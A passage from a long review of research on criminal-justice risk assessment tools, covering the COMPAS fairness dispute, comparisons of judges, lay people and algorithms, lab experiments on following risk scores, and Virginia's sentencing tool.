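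Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which the court itself records. These records still don't separate people who fled from people who forgot, but they depend much less on where police patrol.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about a risk tool's accuracy began in May 2016 with an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters matched COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. Error rates differed greatly by race among the 7,214 people in the main comparison.

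| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The tool's maker, equivant, rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the idea in the third row. A medium or high score meant nearly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly labels as future criminals.

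Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two standards conflict whenever groups have different base rates. For example, imagine a tool that assesses two groups of 100 people. It flags 60% of future offenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
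| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 10% while still catching 30 offenders, the tool could flag only 5 harmless people there. But then 30 of the 35 people flagged in Group A (86%) would reoffend, and a flag would mean very different risks in the two groups.

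In general, let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows that

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both match unless the flags are never wrong. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure, so any tool that met the maker's standard of equal PPV would have had some imbalance in its error rates. Raising the cutoff wouldn't have removed the imbalance. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely to get one as white defendants who didn't reoffend.

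The imbalance can still do harm despite the proof. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone rated high risk. If the penalties were two years for high-risk defendants and one year for the rest, ProPublica's false positive rates would imply that, among defendants who would never have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a high score instead brought drug treatment or a job program, the same imbalance might be an advantage, so the fairness of a score depends partly on what the court does with it.

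Arrest data also weaken the maker's defense. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behavior, a 63% arrest rate among Black defendants could reflect less actual crime than a 59% rate among white defendants. A medium or high score would then mean different things for the two groups.

ProPublica made a separate mistake by including some reoffenders whose follow-up period was too short. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. The racial gap in errors therefore remains, but the scores look less informative. Applying ProPublica's overall error rates to the corrected base rate suggests that about 52% of people rated medium or high had a new arrest, instead of 61%, and about 24% of people rated low did, instead of 31%.

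Among people rated high risk, 61% of men but only 48% of women reoffended within two years. The maker sells a separate version for women, but Broward County wasn't using it, so a judge who read "high risk" the same way for everyone would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

Judges have racial biases too, so rejecting a biased tool doesn't help if the judge who decides instead is more biased. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites research on marginal defendants, the people whom judges only just decide to release. Among them, Black defendants had lower rearrest rates than white defendants, which suggests that judges were holding Black defendants to a stricter standard.

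### Internet users against formulas

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared the accuracy of COMPAS with that of 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offenses. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%.

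Dressel and Farid also built a formula that uses only age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). It did about as well as COMPAS, which has 137 variables. COMPAS's maker, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and don't enter the risk score. That correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why a two-input formula does about as well as a commercial product.

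Participants in the experiment had an easier task than a judge would. They saw a few facts, nearly all useful, and learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a judge has a thick file of mixed quality and may never learn whether the defendant reoffended. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and changed these conditions, using 645 participants and four sets of cases. They asked participants for probabilities and counted anything above 50% as a prediction of reoffending. These are the shares of correct predictions for the two sets from Broward County.

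| | Any new arrest (48% had one) | New violent arrest (11% had one) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own formula | 68% | 89% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Predicting that nobody will have one | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result, and removing the feedback made little difference. In the second column, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS. They greatly overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare it was. COMPAS did no better than predicting that nobody would be violent, though it could still be useful for ranking people by risk.

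Extra information improved the formula's predictions but not people's. In two other sets of cases, Lin and colleagues added ten facts about matters such as work and drinking. In one set, the half of defendants whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison or jail, while a random half would have included 50%. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R, an established risk tool, included 74%, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own formula included 80%. The gap was smaller in the other set, at 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the formula. All the extra facts were consistent and relevant, so real court files, which contain irrelevant and contradictory details, might be even harder for people to use.

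None of these participants were judges, whose experience might help. The little evidence on judges' forecasts suggests they are not very accurate. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which New Jersey judges recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what happened was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

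### The missing outcomes of people in jail

Comparing a tool with judges' actual decisions would be more realistic, but the selective labels problem makes this difficult. The problem also affects ordinary validation studies. If judges jail the most obviously risky people, those they release are more alike and harder to rank, so a tool's AUC may come out too low.

The problem gets worse when a researcher asks what would happen if the tool made the decisions, because it would release some people whom judges jailed. The obvious assumption, that they would behave like released people with the same age, charge and record, can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose two men look identical on paper, but the judge jails one of them because he threatened a witness in the hallway, which isn't in the tool's data. A researcher who gives the jailed man the other man's outcome will underestimate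 his risk.

Judges' other aims, such as keeping a parent at home with small children, also complicate the comparison.

### Strict and lenient judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around part of this problem. Using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, they trained a machine learning model on some cases and tested it on others. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so "crime" in their main results means failure to appear.

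Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested for a new crime. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and accepted it because they were very reluctant to jail anyone.

To find out which, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Among cases from the same courthouse, year and day of the week, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so different judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge jails 10 out of 100 people and a strict judge jails 20 out of 100 similar people, the strict judge's additional ten resemble people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. If strict judges simply tolerate less risk, those additional ten should resemble the riskiest people the lenient judge released.

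In New York, stricter judges did not jail additional defendants in order of predicted risk. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have drawn all the additional defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%, but only about a third came from that group. The rest were spread across lower levels of predicted risk. Overall, judges stricter than the most lenient fifth jailed an additional 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only an additional 6.3 points.

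This is the strongest part of the study. It only requires jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released, so it doesn't depend on guesses about what jailed people would have done.

The better-known results do require such guesses. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a system in which the model ranks all defendants by risk and the court releases the lowest-risk defendants first. For people whom judges had jailed, they used the outcomes of similar people who had been released. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the published estimates are that crime could fall by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% without more crime. In the simulation, arrests for violent crimes also fell, as did the share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic. The results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges had and the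 model lacked, and in national data on about 151,000 felony defendants.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges did so much worse because they relied too heavily on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to be too hard on low-risk people who faced serious ones. For example, a judge might release a shoplifting suspect who had skipped five hearings but jail someone with a clean record who faced a more serious charge.

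Another test suggests that much of the rest was noise. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, instead of what the defendants would do. This model outperformed the real judges by a wide margin, so judges made worse decisions, on average, when they departed from their usual pattern. If they had departed from it because they noticed something useful in a case, they should have outperformed the model. As an example of such noise, Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

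Kleinberg and colleagues still had to assume a lot about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Rambachan's (2024) reanalysis of the same data, which relaxed these assumptions. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behavior. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than the judges alone. Letting it decide every case gave ambiguous results, which depended on how much weight one gives to jailing defendants compared with missed hearings. These findings support correcting some judges in some kinds of cases much more strongly than replacing them all.

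The New York results are also weak evidence about the tools that courts already have. The researchers built their model from local data, and in a Wisconsin trial the PSA's recommendations produced more errors than the judges' own decisions. The simulations also assume that the court follows the ranking every time, but real judges sometimes override a tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) set out to measure how accurate those overrides are.

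### Newer models

Modern AI has not yet clearly improved accuracy when it works from the same few facts. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) tested four commercial language models on 100 cases, including 71 in which the person reoffended. When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku both scored 71% by predicting that everybody would reoffend. With a simpler prompt, their scores fell to 48% and 34%. No model beat 71% with any prompt. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and far stronger ones now exist, but a court should be wary of any forecast that changes this much with the wording of the prompt.

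*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve on a conventional forecast of recidivism. The model's predictions added nothing to the standard variables. Those variables weren't very predictive in that dataset either, so the data may have contained little that any model could use to predict recidivism.

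New kinds of information look more promising. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used text messages from residents of men's and women's units. A language model turned the messages into numbers. Adding these numbers to background facts from before each person's arrival raised the AUC by 23% for women and 29% for men. A 23% increase would take an AUC from 0.55 to 0.68, for example. But a program that scored people's messages might quickly become less accurate, because people would have a strong reason to write messages that improved their scores.

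### How much trust a score deserves

The public seems to overestimate the accuracy of recidivism algorithms, according to a survey reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors*. A judge who did the same would probably rely too much on a high score.

The evidence supports using scores to decide whom to remind of a hearing or check on more often, since a mistake there does little harm and even a moderately accurate ranking is better than none. Using scores to decide whom to jail is harder to justify. In Kentucky, a failure-to-appear score of 5 meant about a 25% chance of missing court. By the threshold formula in the previous section, jailing someone at that risk makes sense only if needless detention is less than a third as bad as a missed hearing, which many people would find hard to accept. For recidivism,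 Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive, which would put the threshold at 28% or lower. Better prediction alone can't settle such a large disagreement about how bad each kind of mistake is.

Judges also shouldn't assume that their impression is more accurate than a score that fits local data. The best reason to depart from the score is a specific fact that is clearly relevant to the risk but missing from the tool, such as a threat against a witness or a medical emergency that explains an earlier missed hearing. A serious current charge is a weaker reason to expect someone to miss court, because New York's judges gave it too much weight.

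## Laboratory experiments on following and rejecting risk scores

Court records rarely show what a judge would have decided without a risk score. Researchers can study the effect of a score by showing the same cases to some people with it and to others without it. Most participants in these experiments have been members of the public recruited online.

### The standard design

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used records of 47,141 felony defendants whom US judges had released before trial. About 30% of the defendants missed court or were arrested again. Green and Chen built a risk tool from five facts about each defendant, such as age and prior convictions. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of COMPAS or the PSA.

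Then 554 people each read 25 short profiles from a pool of 500 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, each defendant's chance of missing a hearing or being arrested again. A randomly chosen 304 of them also saw the tool's estimate.

Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. If p is the prediction and o is 1 when the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise, each prediction scored

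1 − (p − o)².

This formula rewards honest estimates. Someone who believes the true risk is q and reports p expects to score 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which is highest when p = q, so exaggerating in either direction lowers their expected pay.

### Better with advice, but worse than the tool

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
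| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The advice closed about 59% of the gap in average score between people and the tool. Only 24% of those who saw the advice beat the tool. The ten who said they simply followed the advice averaged 0.81, and the nine who said they ignored it averaged 0.77.

Green and Chen measured how far the tool moved people with

influence = (t − c)/(r − c),

where r is the tool's estimate for a defendant, c the average estimate of people who didn't see it, and t the average of those who did. If people on their own say 50%, the tool says 30%, and people who see it say 38%, its influence is 0.6. The actual average was 0.61. That is a lot of weight to give a machine, but it was still under-reliance. Participants saw the same five facts as the tool plus race and gender, so they had little reason to depart from it.

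If the 500 defendants missed court or were arrested at the same rate as the full dataset, someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored 0.791 on average, slightly better than people who read the profiles and saw the tool's estimates. Much of the tool's benefit may have come from showing people how uncommon these outcomes are.

The more confident participants were, the worse they did. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases.

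Participants' responses also differed by the defendant's race. When the tool's estimate was higher than their own, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, which Green and Chen describe as a 25.9% stronger influence. The practical difference was small. Counting each prediction separately, these higher scores raised participants' estimates by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. When the tool's estimate was lower than their own, its influence was almost the same for both groups.

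Participants went above the tool's estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race didn't significantly explain these departures once the researchers accounted for other facts. People added risk for prior arrests and convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average, even though the tool had already counted them. A judge who sees a high score and then adds risk for the defendant's long record also counts that record twice.

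### How often people change their minds

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked participants for a yes-or-no prediction before showing them any advice, then let them revise it. In the main study, 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury, judged 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The researchers told participants the tool was right 68% of the time and paid them a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for accuracy.

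Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%), partly because their initial predictions already matched the tool's 72% of the time. When the two differed, participants switched to the tool's answer only 23% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but they would have reached 68% by always copying the tool.

Participants took too little of the tool's advice, and they don't seem to have been able to tell the good advice from the bad. The published accuracy rates imply that the tool was right in about 64% of the initial disagreements. Participants made 390 changes, 340 toward the tool's answer and 50 away from it. The rates imply that about 59% of these changes corrected an error and the rest created one. Making the same number of changes in each direction at random would have raised accuracy by about as much.

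Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice had more effect when the tool predicted no new crime, because participants changed their answers in that direction 260 times and in the other only 130 times. But their table makes this doubtful. Participants initially disagreed with 1,149 predictions of no new crime and only 309 predictions of a new crime, so they had far more chances to switch to "no". Among those who disagreed, a net 18% switched to the tool's answer when it predicted no crime, and 26% when it predicted one. If anything, these participants were more easily swayed by predictions that a defendant would commit a new crime.

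Two follow-up studies tried to get participants to follow the tool more often. Neither telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended nor paying them for correct predictions made a detectable difference. Paying them to agree with the tool raised the share of predictions they changed from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. Each condition had only 20 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of feedback or of paying for accuracy. The effect of paying for agreement is still relevant to probation offices, because requiring staff to justify every override also gives them an incentive to agree with the tool, though a milder one.

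### Altered scores

Vaccaro and Waldo tested what happens when the score changes. They first gave 225 people profiles of 40 Broward County defendants. People who saw the real COMPAS scores were right 51.0% of the time, and people who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time. The difference was small enough to be chance, which suggests that the scores hardly mattered. A printed warning about possible racial bias made no significant difference either.

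A further experiment suggests that displayed risk scores do influence people's own ratings. Vaccaro and Waldo lowered the scores by up to three points for some participants and raised them by up to three for others. Participants then gave their own risk ratings for the same defendants on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised scores.

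Vaccaro and Waldo call this anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. The experiment can't fully separate anchoring from reasonable trust, because participants were told that these were COMPAS scores, and a real COMPAS score is evidence. Either way, the result is worrying for courts, because if a clerical error adds someone else's convictions to a defendant's record, the score will rise and people's estimates of his risk will probably rise too.

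### How the design changes the result

The same tool can seem to influence people's predictions or have no effect, depending on what researchers ask. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 people to each assess 40 offenders from Pennsylvania. For each offender, participants estimated the probability of a new arrest within three years and made a yes-or-no prediction.

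Participants who answered before and after seeing the tool's estimate moved their own probability estimates an average of 37% of the way toward it. The same people changed only 10% of their yes-or-no predictions, and many of those changes were away from the tool's prediction, so their agreement with it rose only from 62% to 65%. This difference between the two kinds of answer probably partly explains why Green and Chen's participants seemed to lean heavily on the tool while those of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues seemed to ignore it.

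Participants' yes-or-no predictions didn't always match their probability estimates. In about a quarter of the cases where they put the chance of a new arrest below 50%, they still predicted one. Lin and colleagues counted only probabilities above 50% as predictions of a new arrest. Applying that rule to Fogliato's participants would have lowered their false positive rate from 49% to 41% but barely changed their accuracy.

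Fogliato and colleagues also varied when the score appeared. People who gave their own estimate before seeing the score ended up an average of 13.3 percentage points from it, compared with 16.1 for people who saw it from the start. This was the opposite of what the researchers expected. People who had already given an opinion may have felt free to accept advice, while the others wanted to show that they weren't just copying. Accuracy was the same in both groups, whereas *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that answering first improved performance. These results don't contradict Vaccaro and Waldo, who varied the score itself rather than when people saw it.

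Fogliato and colleagues did not find the racial pattern that Green and Chen had reported, since Black defendants' scores had no detectably greater influence on their participants. This is weaker evidence against the pattern than it seems. Fogliato and colleagues counted a result only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 times, and Green and Chen's differences in influence would not have met that threshold. Fogliato's tool also used race as an input, unlike Green and Chen's.

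A more basic problem is that many participants put in little effort. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried Fogliato's survey failed a check on whether they were reading the profiles. Those who passed spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment. With the tool's help, they were right about 57.5% of the time. They would have been right 58% of the time if they had always predicted no arrest.

### When a score changes what people weigh

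A judge must decide how risky a defendant is and how much risk justifies jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether a risk score also affects the second judgment.

If people jail a defendant more often after seeing his risk score, it is hard to tell whether they think he is riskier or have become less willing to accept the same risk. Asking them for both an estimate and a decision would make everyone think about risk, including people who saw no score. Green and Chen therefore had some of the 1,040 participants in their pretrial experiment estimate risk and others decide whether to release or detain defendants, and showed the score to about half of each group. They used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for what the deciders believed.

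Let R be this perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is R = 3, and let d be the chance of detention. The fitted curves were

without the tool: ln[d/(1 − d)] = −2.74 + 0.60R

with the tool: ln[d/(1 − d)] = −3.88 + 0.87R.

| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

The curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%. For the same perceived risk, the tool made people more lenient below that level and harsher above it. In simulations, this change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the gap in detention between them.

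Another 1,100 people handled applications for government home improvement loans. The tool lowered their average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. Green and Chen conclude that seeing a risk score made people more cautious about risk. Participants didn't seem to notice this change, as those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

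The evidence depends on how well one group's risk estimates represent another group's beliefs. People who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy and people who made decisions did not, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the tool. If so, their perceived risk in the loan experiment fell by less than 14 points, and they look more cautious than they were. The steeper pretrial curve could also arise partly because a shared score makes people's beliefs more alike, so the average describes each decider better. Green and Chen rule out a third explanation, that the tool simply made people more confident in their estimates, but the first two seem plausible.

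Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarizes an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in which 340 judges with sentencing experience each read one version of a drug case. The versions differed in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk information. These are the estimated chances that a judge would choose jail or prison over probation.

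| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same risk information made judges harsher toward the poorer man and more lenient toward the richer one. Skeem and her colleagues suggest that poverty can reduce a sentence by making a past crime seem more excusable, or increase it by making a future crime seem more likely. Risk information may have shifted judges' attention from the past to the future.

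Green and Chen point out that the experiment can't confirm this. Perhaps the judges gave risk the same weight as before but took an identical score to mean more danger in the poorer man's case. With about 85 judges per version, each percentage is also uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so the reversal is more reliable than any single figure. The researchers chose a borderline case, in which a judge could reasonably order either probation or jail, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms.

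### Advice that fits what people already believe

Officials may also follow a tool's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In their experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants didn't follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of a special bias toward machines. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it.

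That result came from members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They ran this repeat soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually careful. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for the public.

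Police officers seem to be selective in a different way. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted recommendations that matched their professional judgment and kept to that judgment when the system disagreed. According to *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a summary by the research project ALGOPOL, adding explanations didn't change this.

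Such officers would be well protected against a faulty system but would gain almost nothing from a good one, because an officer who accepts advice only when he already agrees with it makes the same decisions he would make without it. He may make them with more confidence. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people became more confident in their predictions when the tool's prediction matched theirs.

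*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with lay people in an experiment using an AI system for predictive policing. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

### From paid volunteers to judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues justify using lay people partly by arguing that judges differ in experience and local attitudes, which could distort the comparison. This argument isn't very convincing, since random assignment spreads such differences across the groups, as it did in the experiment by Skeem and her colleagues.

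A better defense is that judges make many of the same mistakes as lay people. Green and Chen's 2021 paper cites research in which judges showed similar cognitive and racial biases. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave about eight. If an irrelevant number can sway legal professionals, legal experience probably doesn't protect judges from a wrong risk score.

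The finding that people should have followed the tool more applies less well to judges. Participants in these experiments had almost no information that the tool lacked, so copying it was usually their best strategy. Judges often know relevant facts that the tool doesn't include, so some of their overrides will be right, though they may also use the extra information badly, as Lin's participants did. The experiments can't show how often either happens in court.

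Judges also have reasons for their decisions other than predicted risk. In the Pennsylvania drug cases that Fogliato and colleagues compared, judges jailed 68% of people convicted of felonies and 21% of those convicted of misdemeanors, although the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rates (47% and 45%). A score could change a judge's estimate of risk considerably and still have little effect on a sentence that depends mostly on the seriousness of the crime.

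Real hearings also have lawyers. A defense lawyer might point out that a score rested on another man's conviction, and a prosecutor might urge the judge to take a high score seriously, but these participants heard no such arguments. Lawyers might reduce over-reliance by exposing errors, though they might also make selective adherence worse by giving a judge an argument for whichever side she already favored. The possibility of appeal could push her toward the score if she thinks a decision that matches it is easier to defend. Researchers could test some of this fairly easily by adding a short argument from each side to the profiles.

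Laboratory experiments probably underestimate how readily judges follow a recommendation to release someone, because nobody blames an anonymous participant when a released defendant commits a crime. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied real bail judges and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because the recommendations shielded judges from blame.

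## What court records show when judges receive risk scores

Researchers can't observe the same hearing with and without a risk score, but they can compare defendants whose cases were much alike except for what the judge learned from the tool. They can do this because states often introduce a tool on a fixed date, for only some defendants, and with a sharp cutoff between low and high scores.

Two of the best-studied examples are Virginia, where a tool advised judges on sentencing, and Kentucky, where one advised them on bail. Judges in both states rejected a large share of the recommendations, but the recommendations still changed their decisions.

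### Virginia's check box

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a points-based risk tool to identify them, and courts statewide began using it in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent record and would normally have gone to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines.

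If someone scored below a cutoff, the front page of the file had a checked box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could then choose probation, or in some cases a shorter jail term instead of prison, and still comply with the guidelines. A sentence in the ordinary range complied too, so a judge who ignored the box didn't have to explain why.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compares people just above and just below the cutoff, who pose almost the same risk but differ in whether their box is checked. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The two groups had similar ages, recent convictions and guideline sentences, so staff don't seem to have been adjusting scores to get particular people under the cutoff.

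The check box influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether it also reduced incarceration overall by comparing eligible defendants with ineligible ones in the two years before and after the tool was introduced. If sentences had changed in the same way for both groups, the cause would probably have been something other than the tool. They found no change in how often eligible defendants went to jail or prison, or for how long.

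This was because the tool shortened sentences by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and lengthened them by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had meant the box only as a reason for leniency, but judges seem to have taken its absence as a reason to sentence more harshly.

Virginia's tool for sex offenders had the opposite purpose, which was to allow longer sentences for people at high risk. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged. People just above the lowest cutoff did get longer sentences. But after the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences fell by about 24%, apparently because judges became more lenient toward those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suspect, as several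 judges had told them, that judges could point to a low score as a second opinion if a lenient sentence went wrong.

### Why public safety didn't improve

If the tool had helped judges lock up the more dangerous defendants, Virginia could have had less crime with the same number of people behind bars. Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that this happened. In their main analysis, the share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most other versions of the analysis showed no clear change.

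The tool had some predictive value, so the reason doesn't seem to be that it was useless. Among people who avoided jail and prison, the riskiest tenth had a recidivism rate about 14 percentage points higher than the safest tenth. A more complex model that the researchers built did no better. Still, the score explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, so even a judge who followed it closely would have been wrong about many people.

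There is also evidence against the possibility that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend later, cancelling out the benefit of locking them up. People just above the cutoff served more time than those just below it and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

Stevenson and Doleac favor the explanation that judges didn't want to lock up young people. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier stays in jail or prison add only 9. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and guideline sentence. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', compared with 15 in a simulation in which judges always followed it.

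Whether these judges under-relied on the tool depends on what a sentence is for. If its only purpose is to prevent crime, they ignored one of the best predictors available. But courts have long treated young people as less to blame, and a judge can believe a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him. This also weakens the case that judges are poor forecasters, because some of what looks like prediction error in studies comparing them with algorithms may be deliberate mercy, perhaps even in bail cases, where judges are legally required to consider only risk.

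Some departures from the tool don't look like principled leniency. Judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to show leniency to a high-scoring Black defendant than to a white defendant with the same score and guideline sentence. The racial gap in sentencing didn't detectably change statewide, but in the half of courts where the check box seemed to matter most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average and were less likely to receive leniency when their scores were high.

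Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. They checked whether judges tended to depart from the tool when the researchers' own model rated the person's risk differently, and found no relationship. This test can't account for information that never reached the records, such as what a witness said in court.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people's sentences would have been longer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that recidivism would have been slightly higher in this simulation, which relied on the assumption that people judges locked up would have behaved like released people with the same score. Virginia's legislature might well have accepted that tradeoff, since it adopted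 the tool to save prison beds.

### How Virginia's judges lost interest

According to the 2019 version of the study, the check box mattered less over time. We would expect the opposite if officials defer more to a tool as they get used to it. The jump in sentence length at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people whom judges spared fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

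The effects of training and novelty in the first years may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and learned little from it. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the tool to going to psychics in an interview.

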